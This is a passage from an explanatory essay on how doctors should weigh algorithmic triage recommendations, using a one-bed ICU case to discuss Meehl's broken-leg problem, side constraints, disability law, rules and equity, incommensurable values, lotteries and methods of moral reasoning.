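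In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact missing from a formula. A sociologist uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the formula gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the 0.90. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's data contained none, but anyone can work out that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

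Patient A could have a broken leg in this sense. A new scan, not yet in the record, might show bleeding in A's brain, which would make the blood thinners in the treatment extremely dangerous. The doctor can name this fact, and it would lower the chances of any patient who had it. A sense that patient B is "a fighter" doesn't pass this test unless there is some reason to think that patients who give doctors this impression survive more often.

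The fact that every patient is unique is also not enough reason to depart from the statistics. Meehl's contemporary Gordon Allport objected to reasoning that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The delinquent will indeed either reoffend or not, but this is true of everyone, so it gives no reason to depart from the statistics in one case and not in another, and someone still has to decide each case.

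Meehl also warned that people find too many broken legs. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that when clinicians are free to overrule a formula, they do so wrongly more often than rightly. In a hypothetical example, a tool that chooses between two options is right in 80 cases out of 100. In two of the other 20, the doctor knows of a real broken leg and corrects the decision. The doctor also overrules the tool in ten further cases on hunches that are no better than chance. The tool was right in about eight of those ten, so overruling it adds about eight errors and corrects about two. The number of right decisions falls from 80 to about 76, even though the doctor spotted every broken leg.

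Designers sometimes leave a fact out on purpose. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that the person making the final decision may see things the algorithm is not allowed to process, such as race or gender, and may act on them without realising it. A doctor who wants to use a missing fact should therefore ask why it is missing, since it may have been left out to protect people, unlike the broken leg in the sociologist's formula.

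### An objective the person rejects

To apply the certainty test, the doctor imagines a life-years tool whose predictions are certain. If the doctor would follow that tool, the worry is about the actual tool's estimates, and the doctor should ask how reliable they are. If the doctor would still refuse to let A's two extra years decide, even knowing that the bed would save whichever patient got it, the doctor disagrees with the tool's objective. The flip point of λ = 0.43 then shows how little the doctor must value additional years for B to rank ahead of A.

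It helps to find out what the algorithm's objective is for before rejecting it. In the employment service that Tschiatschek and colleagues describe, managers may want to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications as well as get as many people as possible into work. An adviser who knows only about the aim of getting people into work could mistake a deliberate policy for an error and undo it case by case.

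### Constraints and heavy weights

An objection based on a constraint also survives the certainty test. Two changes to the one-bed case help distinguish it from an objection to the objective. Suppose A would live another 40 years instead of 10, so that the tool favours A by 20.0 to 4.4. A doctor who now gives A the bed thought only that the tool gave years too much weight. A doctor who still refuses may think that years should never count, or that B's disability should never count against B. To find out which, suppose instead that B has 8 years left because of age rather than disability. Someone who thinks years should never count will still object, while someone whose concern was disability may not.

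A constraint differs from even a very heavy weight. A designer could make software subtract 100 life-years from a plan's score for each patient the plan discriminates against. The software would then accept discrimination against one patient whenever this gained more than 100 life-years. Under a constraint, the designer removes any plan that discriminates before the software compares the rest.

Giving a value infinite weight doesn't turn it into a constraint. Software that tried above all to minimise discrimination would discriminate against one patient if that were the only way to prevent discrimination against three others. The philosopher Robert Nozick called restrictions that forbid this kind of exchange "side constraints". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, his view forbids killing one innocent person even if nothing else will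 stop a murderer from killing three. For Nozick, the main reason not to murder is that each person has a status that limits what anyone else may do to them, not that there should be as few murders as possible.

Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone who has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later is compensated, because the person who suffers also benefits. When one person suffers so that others can benefit, no one is compensated in this way. According to the encyclopedia, a utilitarian can reply that it is rational to reduce suffering no matter whose it is, and that the operation is a case involving only one person. Nozick also left open whether constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". A constraint with an exception for catastrophes still differs from a weight, because benefits short of preventing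 a catastrophe don't count against it at all.

The rights Nozick lists would not help B, because they protect people from what others might do to them and give nobody a claim to a hospital bed. A constraint that protects B has to come from somewhere else, such as the law against discrimination.

In the United States, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits hospitals and other organisations that receive federal money from discriminating against disabled people. The Department of Health and Human Services updated the detailed requirements in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). One of them, *Value assessment methods* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits these organisations from refusing disabled people a service, or giving them worse access to it, because of a measure that treats extra years of life as worth less when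 the patient is disabled. The text makes no exception for large benefits.

Suppose a tool counted each year of B's life as 0.7 of a year because of B's disability, which would cut B's score from 4.4 to about 3.1. The American rule clearly covers that discount. It is less clear whether the rule covers the life-years tool, which counts each of B's years in full but predicts fewer of them. The German statute that the Federal Constitutional Court struck down would have ruled out both. The American rule also applies to doctors' own judgments. According to Nassau Suffolk Law Services, a legal-aid organisation in New York, it prohibits treatment decisions based on the belief that a disabled person's life has less value. A doctor who overrides a tool because of that belief also breaks the rule.

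The ban on such measures appears to still be in force. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) amended the same regulation in May 2026, but it gives organisations more time to make their websites and apps accessible. A separate HHS proposal to amend the 2024 rule is about gender identity disorders. Anyone relying on the ban may also want to check the outcome of the lawsuit that Texas and 16 other states brought against the 2024 rule in September 2024.

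### A rule that misfires

Aristotle's *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, explains why even a good law can give the wrong answer. Laws are general, but human affairs vary so much that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. The lawgiver therefore writes what is right in most cases, knowing there will be exceptions. When an exception comes up, Aristotle thinks it right to decide as the lawgiver would have done "if he were present". He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit each stone.

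Equity does not help B in the one-bed case as it stands, because the designers of a life-years tool foresaw patients like B. They knew that some patients have shorter life expectancies, and they built the tool to count fewer years for them. A doctor who objects therefore disagrees with the tool's objective.

A small addition to the case would change this. Suppose the tool also takes points off any patient who arrived from another hospital in the past day, to discourage other hospitals from sending away patients they could treat. B spent last night at another hospital because this hospital's own ward flooded. Penalising B does nothing to discourage such transfers, so whoever wrote the rule would surely have made an exception. The flood still isn't a broken leg, because it doesn't affect either patient's chances.

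The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues for following some rules even when they give the wrong result. His *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds drive. A police officer who could ignore the limit whenever a driver seemed mature would be treating it as a rule of thumb.

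Schauer accepts that following rules will produce some unjust or silly results, but he argues that people who are free to correct those results will also make mistakes, and may make more of them. It isn't immoral to prefer a procedure that leads to six mistakes in a thousand over one that leads to ten, even if the six include some that anyone could have seen. The doctor who spotted every broken leg, for example, still did worse than the tool. People also tend to overestimate their own judgment, so they can't be relied on to notice their own mistakes.

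Schauer's other argument is about power. Even if the present Congress could improve the American Constitution by rewriting it, it would not have the right to do so. Similarly, a doctor may be right that a hospital's rule is poor without being the person who should change it.

When the literal wording of a law leads to a result that seems wrong, American courts have sometimes followed it and sometimes not. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will and the statute entitled him to the property. Schauer notes that many other courts long allowed such killers to inherit. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court held that people who filed on December 31 had missed a deadline of "before December 31", although Congress almost certainly meant the end of the year.

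Schauer explains this pattern by saying that rules have presumptive force. An official follows a rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and looks only briefly for one instead of reconsidering the whole case. The philosopher Gerald Postema objects that this amounts to weighing the value of having rules along with everything else. Schauer answers that an official who presumes in favor of a rule can't decide that it carries no weight in a particular case.

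The flooded ward is a strong candidate for an exception even on Schauer's view, since the rule clearly gives the wrong result there and a life may depend on correcting it. His argument about mistakes also depends on who is deciding. He says that rules are better for some officials and institutions than for others, and if a hospital's doctors made fewer mistakes with exceptions than without them, his argument would favour exceptions. Herrington (2004) recounts in *Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things* that English courts of law once applied the rules, while a separate court of equity could correct the results. A hospital could do something similar by having a second doctor approve each exception.

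### Discomfort and prejudice

An objection that feels like a matter of principle can be a reaction to how somebody has described the choice. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies sacred values, which a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. He calls exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

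Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people to judge a hospital director's decision. In the taboo version, the director could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between that boy and another. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he took a long time. The researchers combined participants' answers into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

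In the taboo version, when Robert saved Johnny instead of the money, average outrage was 1.51 if he decided quickly and 3.43 if he decided slowly. Johnny lived either way, so people were angrier only because Robert had thought about it for longer. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. People's anger therefore depended partly on what kind of choice they thought Robert was making, which can depend on the wording. For example, the taboo version doesn't mention that a million dollars' worth of better equipment might save several other children. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as a routine or tragic one.

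A doctor can test for this by describing the choice in different ways. "The computer rates B's life as worth less" sounds like a taboo trade-off, while "A or B will probably die tonight, and A has longer to live" describes a tragic one. If the doctor objects only to the first description, the objection may have been a reaction to its wording. But the second description also leaves out B's disability, and the doctor may have been right to object to its role in the choice. A hospital that wanted to save money could also describe almost any cut as tragic. The objection deserves more trust if the doctor still holds it after considering a description that includes everything each patient stands to lose and why.

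Sacred values can also let people skip a difficult trade-off and feel that they have done the right thing, as the MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* observes. But strong feelings often protect something worth protecting. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues found that people committed to racial equality were the least likely to use statistics linked to race, and the angriest at those who did. Such people may accept that a statistic is accurate and still think it wrong to judge individuals by it. They are then claiming a moral limit on how the statistic is used, and others can ask for their reasons.

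Prejudice is harder to detect, because people rarely recognize their own. One check is to swap the patients' characteristics and keep the numbers the same. Suppose a tool designed to save the most lives recommends patient B, who is disabled, over patient A, who is not, and a doctor resists. If the doctor would accept the same recommendation with A disabled and B not, B's disability influenced the decision. The swap shows only that disability made a difference, so the doctor then has to explain why it should. A doctor who would be unwilling to write the reason in B's notes should suspect that it isn't a good one.

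After all these checks, a doctor may find that the figures are right, no fact is missing, and no constraint or exception decides the case. The doctor may also accept that both lives and life-years matter, and still be unable to say who should get the bed. There may be a right answer that the doctor hasn't found, or neither option may be better than the other.

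## Choices in which neither option is better

A doctor who still can't say who should get the bed might conclude that A and B have equal claims to it. The small-improvement test is a way to check this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, slightly improving the legal career would make it better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to, so the careers were not equally good.

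The test in Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) requires every comparison to be about the same thing, such as the strength of a patient's claim to a bed. It also uses A+, a slightly improved version of A.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
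5. A is therefore not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

In the one-bed case, suppose the doctor judges that neither patient has the stronger claim. A new test then shows that A would live another 10.5 years instead of 10, which raises A's expected gain from 5.0 life-years to 5.25. If the doctor thinks that years count for anything, A's claim is now slightly stronger than before. If the two claims had been equal, the extra six months would have made A's claim the stronger one. A doctor who still can't decide between the patients therefore has to conclude that the claims were not equal to begin with.

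Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can lack a common unit without being incommensurable. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, as Chang points out, but the achievement is obviously worth more. A hard choice, as the term is used here, is a choice between incommensurable options. Better information would not settle it.

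Standard decision theory has no place for such choices because of an axiom called completeness. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Completeness says that for any two options x and y,

x ≽ y or y ≽ x

The payoff function u in Agrawal and colleagues' model gives every outcome a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so in the model either one option is better or the two are equally good.

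### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what the test reveals, and some think it reveals only our ignorance. Someone who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a paperback is slipped into one of them. Still, one suitcase is heavier or they weigh the same. Likewise, A's claim may be stronger or weaker than B's by an amount too small for anyone to detect. Some philosophers add that the language of comparison allows no possibilities besides better, worse and equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one such argument is that, as a point of logic, one of any two things is at least as good as the other.

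Chang replies with cases where ignorance seems impossible. A diner tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner still doesn't prefer the improved pie to the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight to notice, the cook can add more cream. Nobody is better placed than the diner to judge what tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

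That works well for desserts, but a doctor has no such authority over the strength of two patients' claims. Chang argues that people can be certain enough to act without knowing for sure. Someone can be confident enough that they switched off the kitchen lights not to go home and check, but they would need to be far more confident that they hadn't left a baby in a hot car. By this standard, a doctor choosing between two lives needs to be very confident that neither claim is stronger. The ignorance view is therefore more plausible for the one-bed case than for the choice between pie and sorbet.

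Raz accepted the test's result and called the options incomparable. In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) describes this as the view that it is false that one option is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. The best argument for it is that these seem to be the only ways two things can compare, so if none of them holds, the options cannot be compared. Raz thought people could still choose rationally. Someone offered a pear or a banana may simply want the pear, and that makes it reasonable to take the pear, even though wanting it does not make it better.

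Chang objects that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted in the comparison from the start, and if it doesn't, bringing it in later changes the question. Even if Raz is right about the fruit, his solution doesn't help the doctor, because what the doctor happens to want is not a reason to give either patient the bed.

Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth way for two things to compare. Options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, and the difference between them favours neither. Two student essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but badly developed and the other because it is well written but only repeats the lectures. Unlike equality, parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The sorbet is on a par with both the plain pie and the pie with cream, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

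The main argument that such options are comparable relies on a series of small changes. Suppose the bed would give A only one more day of life. A's claim would then be weaker than B's, so the two claims would be comparable. Suppose A's expected gain then increases one day at a time until it reaches 5.0 life-years. Chang thinks that such a small change can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, the claims are still comparable. Since neither is stronger and they aren't equal, they must compare in some fourth way.

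This argument looks like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must also be a heap. If one more day can never end comparability, similar reasoning suggests that one more day can never stop A's claim from being the weaker one, which is false once A stands to gain 40 years. The argument may still be sound, but it needs a reason to trust small steps in the first case and not in the second.

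Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks that "better" is vague, like "bald" or "redder than". Some colours are definitely redder than a reddish orange, some definitely aren't, and others are borderline cases. Broome applies this to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who could stay with a mother who badly needed him or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey were easy, and staying would definitely be better if it were nearly hopeless. For journeys of intermediate difficulty, it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that leaving is better. On this view, the small-improvement test fails at its first step, because it isn't definitely true that neither option is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this objection when it argues that the test can't distinguish incomparability from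 vagueness.

The best argument for vagueness is its simplicity. Everyone accepts that "better" has borderline cases, so if these explain hard choices, there is no need for incomparability or a fourth relation. Broome also argues that the case for A should get steadily stronger as A's life expectancy rises. Vagueness explains this, because A has the stronger claim under more and more of the ways to make "stronger claim" precise. If there were a range of life expectancies in which A's claim was definitely neither stronger nor weaker, the case for A would apparently stop getting stronger within that range. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive.

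Broome once made a more ambitious argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if x is definitely not better than y, but it isn't definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He likes to spend holidays in large countries and cares about nothing else in a destination. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so the principle makes France definitely better and therefore definitely large. The same comparison between France and China makes France definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions.

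Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without relying on the principle. But Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability, so showing that "better" is vague does not rule out incommensurability. Chang objects that people may settle a vague matter however they like, by making a word more precise, and that hard choices are too substantial to settle that way. A defender of vagueness can answer that the one-bed case is grave because somebody will probably die, whatever the logical relation between the two claims.

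The dispute remains open, but a doctor can still learn from it. If Raz, Chang or Broome is right, further tests on A and B will not show which is better unless they change the figures a good deal. If one option is better and the doctor just doesn't know which, more thought about what matters might still reveal it.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang argues that systems designed to find the best option can't recognise hard choices (the Identification Problem) and couldn't settle them by deliberation even if they did (the Resolution Problem).

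A weighted sum rules out hard choices by assumption. Once the designer has fixed the weights, every option has a total, so the options are either ranked or tied. The life-years tool can output 5.0 for one patient and 4.4 for the other, but it cannot show that neither has the better claim. Even a tie wouldn't indicate a hard choice, because the smallest improvement to either option would break it.

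A Pareto frontier keeps the objectives separate, but it can still include options that are easy to rank. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the frontier because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake.

The frontier also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose a shopper can have 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper likes the two bundles equally, so an extra orange in either would make that shopper prefer it. Another can't rank the bundles, and still can't rank them with the extra orange. Both bundles are on the frontier for both shoppers, because each has more of one fruit and less of the other. The frontier depends only on the quantities of fruit, so it doesn't show how the shoppers' preferences differ.

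It is also hard to tell from people's choices whether they thought either option was better. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after long thought, and the booking is the same in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data for training AI generally have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that a single person can hold several conflicting values and may have no authoritative answer. Designers could add an "incommensurable" button, but Wang doubts that most people could distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference.

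Wang suggests a different design, which borrows an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each rank the options in a permissible way. The software would contain several models with different weights and would recommend an option only if all of them agreed. In the one-bed case, the weights could be values of λ, which sets how much additional years count. Suppose the hospital regards every λ from 0.2 to 0.7 as reasonable and leaves the other figures unchanged.

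| A's further years if A survives | λ above which a model recommends A | Models with λ from 0.2 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.81 | All recommend B |
| 10 | 0.43 | Disagree |
| 10.5 | 0.35 | Disagree |
| 14 | 0.17 | All recommend A |

The additional six months do not end the disagreement, just as a small improvement to one option does not settle a hard choice for a doctor. Somebody still has to choose the range of λ, which is also a value judgment. The table also fits more than one explanation. Broome could read each λ as one way of making "stronger claim" precise, and someone who believes in a single correct λ could read the range as a measure of ignorance. But for a doctor it may be enough to know that reasonable weights rank these two patients differently, and a tool could report that today without settling which explanation is right.

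Wang has not built or tested this design, but it suggests that the Identification Problem comes from a common way of building software and could be fixed. Language models can call a choice hard and explain why, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would write, not weighing the options. A hospital that only wanted a warning that a choice is hard might be content with a good prediction, though Wang doubts that existing data are good enough to train a model to make one.

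The Resolution Problem is more fundamental. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means going from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. Flipping a coin selects an option but leaves the choice just as hard. People resolve hard choices by rethinking their priorities, and Sartre's student would have become a somewhat different person by doing so. Some software can adjust its own objectives, but only through procedures its designers set for their own purposes. Wang is unsure that anyone should want more than this, since a machine that rewrote its priorities would be harder to understand and control. The problem is less pressing for decision-support systems, because a person makes the decision.

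### Handing the choice to a person

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from parity. Machine learning needs an objective that can be reduced to a single number, and human values sometimes can't be. Goodman's main example is fairness. When rival definitions of fairness are on a par, only people can commit to one, and a machine can then apply it.

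Chang thinks designers can address this with the proposed Parity Framework, under which software could report that one option is better, that the options are equally good, or that the choice is hard, and would pass hard choices to a person. In recruitment, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the software would alert a hiring committee, whose members would say which values matter most in the case. Their answer would change how the software ranks later candidates. The committee must actually decide, even if the software could have predicted the result. As Cheng reports the argument in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, people's commitments change what they value, so software that acts on a commitment nobody has made no longer matches their values.

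Wang has several criticisms of Chang and Goodman:

- Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI the argument is about, and Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning. Neither of them deals with language models.
- They don't explain why machines must recognise hard choices when people have long been content with ordinary software that doesn't.
- They define hard choices in terms of reasons, and machines don't respond to reasons.
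- They offer nothing constructive.

Wang also points out that handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which has to act in an instant.

The complaint about vagueness is fair, but some of the others have less force against a tool that advises a doctor, who is already there to make the choice. The tool can report that reasonable weights give different answers without itself responding to reasons. And the Parity Framework is a constructive proposal, whatever its prospects. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang also gives a reason for flagging hard choices. If well-meaning parents made every hard choice for their child, the child would end up living the parents' idea of a life, even if the parents never chose badly. Similarly, a hospital that let a tool settle all its hard choices would end up with the designers'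 values, even if no single recommendation was wrong.

Engineers have built little of the framework so far. Chang leads the work with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists the work among the projects it funds. The Faculty of Law describes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models, and the team is also making a prototype app to help individuals with their own hard choices. In the February 2026 interview, Chang still described teaching AI to recognise hard choices as an expensive task for the future. Even if the mathematics works in a toy model, the software might flag the wrong cases on a hospital ward, or so many that staff stop reading the alerts.

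### Commitments and lotteries

Once the choice reaches a person, Chang advises them to commit. Some reasons come from the facts, such as a lawyer's salary. In a hard choice these reasons don't favour either option, but Chang thinks people can create new ones by committing to something. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gains a new reason to become a philosopher, and philosophy may then be the better choice for them. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. Chang regards drifting as rational too, but calls it "a shame" in the Cherwell interview.

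In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that flipping a coin is always permissible when the options are incomparable or the matter is vague, but "never intrinsically permissible" when the options are on a par. Being on a par does not itself make a coin toss permissible, but there can be outside reasons for one, such as saving time. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, though it would seem out of place for Sartre's student.

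Commitment makes most sense when the person who commits also lives with the result. If a doctor commits to equality and gives B the bed, A loses a chance of survival because of the doctor's commitment. A might accept that B had the stronger claim, but it is much harder to see why the doctor's will should make B's claim stronger. Chang also distinguishes commitments from promises. A commitment needs nobody else's agreement, and a person can drop it at any moment. That freedom is attractive in private life, but patients need to know that day and night doctors will apply the same priorities.

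An institution has a better case for committing on other people's behalf if it has the authority to set the policy, consults those affected and publishes the result before anyone knows which patients it will favour. The British health service did something like this with its liver score, and patients' organisations could then see the policy and argue against it. But a public rule binds the doctors in such a system, and it would bind them even if none of them had committed to anything in Chang's sense.

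The philosophers who defend lotteries start from the individual people who want the bed. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six have an even chance. Each of the six would lose only their own life, and nobody would suffer the five losses combined. Many people find a coin toss hard to accept when the numbers differ. The one-bed case has one person on each side, so tossing a coin there doesn't require ignoring how many people could be saved, only denying that A's two additional years should decide.

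Broome's *Fairness* (1990) offers an argument for lotteries that doesn't depend on Taurek's. If someone has a claim to a good, they are owed it, and fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A bed can't be divided, so giving it to the patient with the slightly stronger claim leaves the other with nothing, although their claim was nearly as strong. A lottery gives each of them a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good itself. This can justify a lottery even when the claims are only roughly equal. Broome adds that fairness is not all that matters, so a large enough loss of benefit can outweigh it.

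Chang can accept Broome's conclusion, because Broome bases the case for a lottery on what the hospital owes each patient, not on how the two options compare. That reason does not apply to a choice between careers, because the person choosing owes nothing to either career. This difference helps explain why a coin toss can seem fair for choosing between patients but frivolous for choosing between careers.

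A lottery between A and B would sacrifice little expected benefit. An even draw would gain an expected 4.7 life-years, compared with 5.0 for always choosing A, and save an expected 0.525 lives, compared with 0.55 for always choosing B. A hospital could also weight the draw by the strength of each claim. A would have a 53 per cent chance if claims were measured by life-years, and B would have a 52 per cent chance if they were measured by survival gain. The choice of objective therefore barely changes the odds in a weighted draw, whereas it decides the outcome when the tool picks a winner. If A stood to gain 40 years instead of 10, an even draw would sacrifice an expected 7.8 life-years, and Broome's exception might well apply.

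People can also toss a coin to avoid the work of judging. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge from office, in part for tossing a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. A hospital that wanted to use lotteries would have to compare the patients' claims first and hold a draw only when its published policy called for one. The policy could, for example, call for a draw whenever models with reasonable weights give conflicting recommendations.

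Commitments and lotteries treat like cases alike in different ways. Suppose a committee commits to giving years of life enough weight for A to get the bed, and the hospital narrows its range of λ to values above 0.43. Every later pair of patients whose flip point is below 0.43 will then be an easy case, and the bed will go to whoever has more years to live. Those patients are treated consistently, but their cases were settled by one night's decision in which nobody considered them. Had the committee sided with B, the range would have been narrowed to values below 0.43, and some of the patients with more years to live would have lost the bed. A hospital ten miles away might make the opposite commitment. Chang can call both hospitals rational, but to a patient the outcome would seem to depend on which hospital the ambulance went to. To avoid this, a national service would need to make one commitment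 for all its hospitals.

A lottery gives patients in the same position the same chance but not the same result. This makes decisions less consistent, though a patient who loses can't complain that somebody thought less of them. Leaving each doctor to pick would be worse, because people who think they are picking arbitrarily can still favour patients who are younger, more talkative or more like themselves. If neither choice is wrong, no single case will reveal this bias, and the hospital would have to look through a year's records to find it.

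## Ways of reasoning to a decision

A doctor choosing between A and B is unlikely to succeed by finding the correct moral theory and deducing the answer from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives two reasons. First, people judge a moral theory partly by what it implies about particular cases, and they change the theory when an implication still seems wrong on reflection. Second, any theory that captures morality's complexity will contain principles that conflict, and no set of priority rules is likely to cover every conflict. The doctor therefore needs a way to reason when principles conflict.

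### Making the principles more precise

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposes specifying conflicting norms, which means making them more precise. Most norms are vague. A doctor facing two that conflict adds detail to one or both until they no longer conflict in the case at hand, instead of asking which matters more. The detail can concern who must act, towards whom, when, by what means or for what purpose. It must be relevant to the original norm, and anyone who follows the more precise version must also be doing what the original required. For example, "respect patients' wishes" could become "follow a patient's written instructions if the patient was competent when writing them".

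In the one-bed case, the conflicting norms might be "use the bed to save as much life as possible" and "do not disadvantage people for being disabled". Suppose the hospital specifies the second norm as "do not let a disability lower a patient's priority unless it lowers the chance of surviving the present illness". B's disability shortens B's life only after recovery, so the hospital must ignore the two lost years and credit B with the same 10 years as A. B then gets the bed, with 5.5 life-years to A's 5.0.

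But the hospital could also have specified that norm as "do not count a year of a disabled person's life as worth less than anyone else's". The life-years tool already complies with this version, and A wins by 5.0 to 4.4. Both versions are faithful to the original norm, but they lead to different patients being chosen. The most serious objection to specification is that it makes a norm precise without showing which precise version is right. Richardson answers that people should choose the version that makes their norms as a whole most coherent, which means they also need a way to judge coherence.

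Specifying a principle once may not be enough either. Germany's former triage statute made "save lives" more precise, but it could still have left a doctor unable to choose between A and B.

The usual alternative is to weigh the norms against each other. Richardson objected that weighing relies too heavily on intuition to help colleagues solve a problem together. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, Beauchamp accepts that resolving such conflicts requires judgment, in law as in ethics, but denies that the result is arbitrary if the person stays within what the principles demand. That is reasonable, but the principles would permit giving the bed to either A or B. *Principlism's Balancing Act* objects that specifying and weighing both require a theory of what is good for people, which the standard principles of medical ethics lack. In the one-bed case, such a theory would have to explain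 how much two additional years of life are worth. Specification at least gives colleagues an explicit norm they can criticise and apply to the next two patients, whereas a doctor who weighs norms privately may leave them nothing to examine.

### Comparing the case with settled ones

Casuistry is reasoning by comparing a new case with paradigms, which are cases whose answers the people involved already accept. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They thought that in a society divided over moral theory, people may have to rely more on the cases they can agree about.

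The casuist begins by describing the case. Medieval Catholic casuists worked through a list of questions, such as who does the action, to whom, where, when, why and by what means, to avoid missing important features. The casuist then finds the closest paradigms, notes how the new case differs from each, and decides which one it resembles in the ways that matter.

Suppose the hospital's staff all accept two judgments. First, if one patient would recover and live for decades and another would die of cancer within a week of leaving intensive care, the bed should go to the first patient. Second, if two patients have the same chances but one has a disability that will shorten life by a few months, those months should not decide who gets the bed. A and B would both live for years after recovery, and the two-year gap between them comes from a disability, so their situation looks more like the second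 case. If the two years don't count, A's only advantage disappears, and B's larger gain in survival favours B.

Someone could reply that two years is much longer than a few months. Casuistry has little to offer here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that little useful can be said about how to choose between competing analogies. Its example is a contract for surrogate motherhood, which resembles hiring a babysitter because it pays for child care, and resembles prostitution because it pays for intimate use of a body. The comparison someone finds more natural may just reflect what they already think of surrogacy. *Getting Down to Cases*, a critique of Jonsen and Toulmin's method, also identifies problems with deciding which cases are morally significant and with relying on consensus. Most respondents in the British triage survey put a patient with a profound learning disability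 second. A hospital that treated that verdict as a paradigm might build a prejudice into every later comparison.

People can also overgeneralize from a sound comparison. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two greedy cousins who would each inherit a house if a boy died. One finds the boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him, while the other finds the water already running and lets him drown. The cousins seem equally bad, and Rachels took this to undermine the general distinction between killing and letting die. Shelly Kagan calls this kind of inference the additive fallacy, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another. It would be the same mistake to argue that 10 years should count for more than 8 because decades should count for more than a week.

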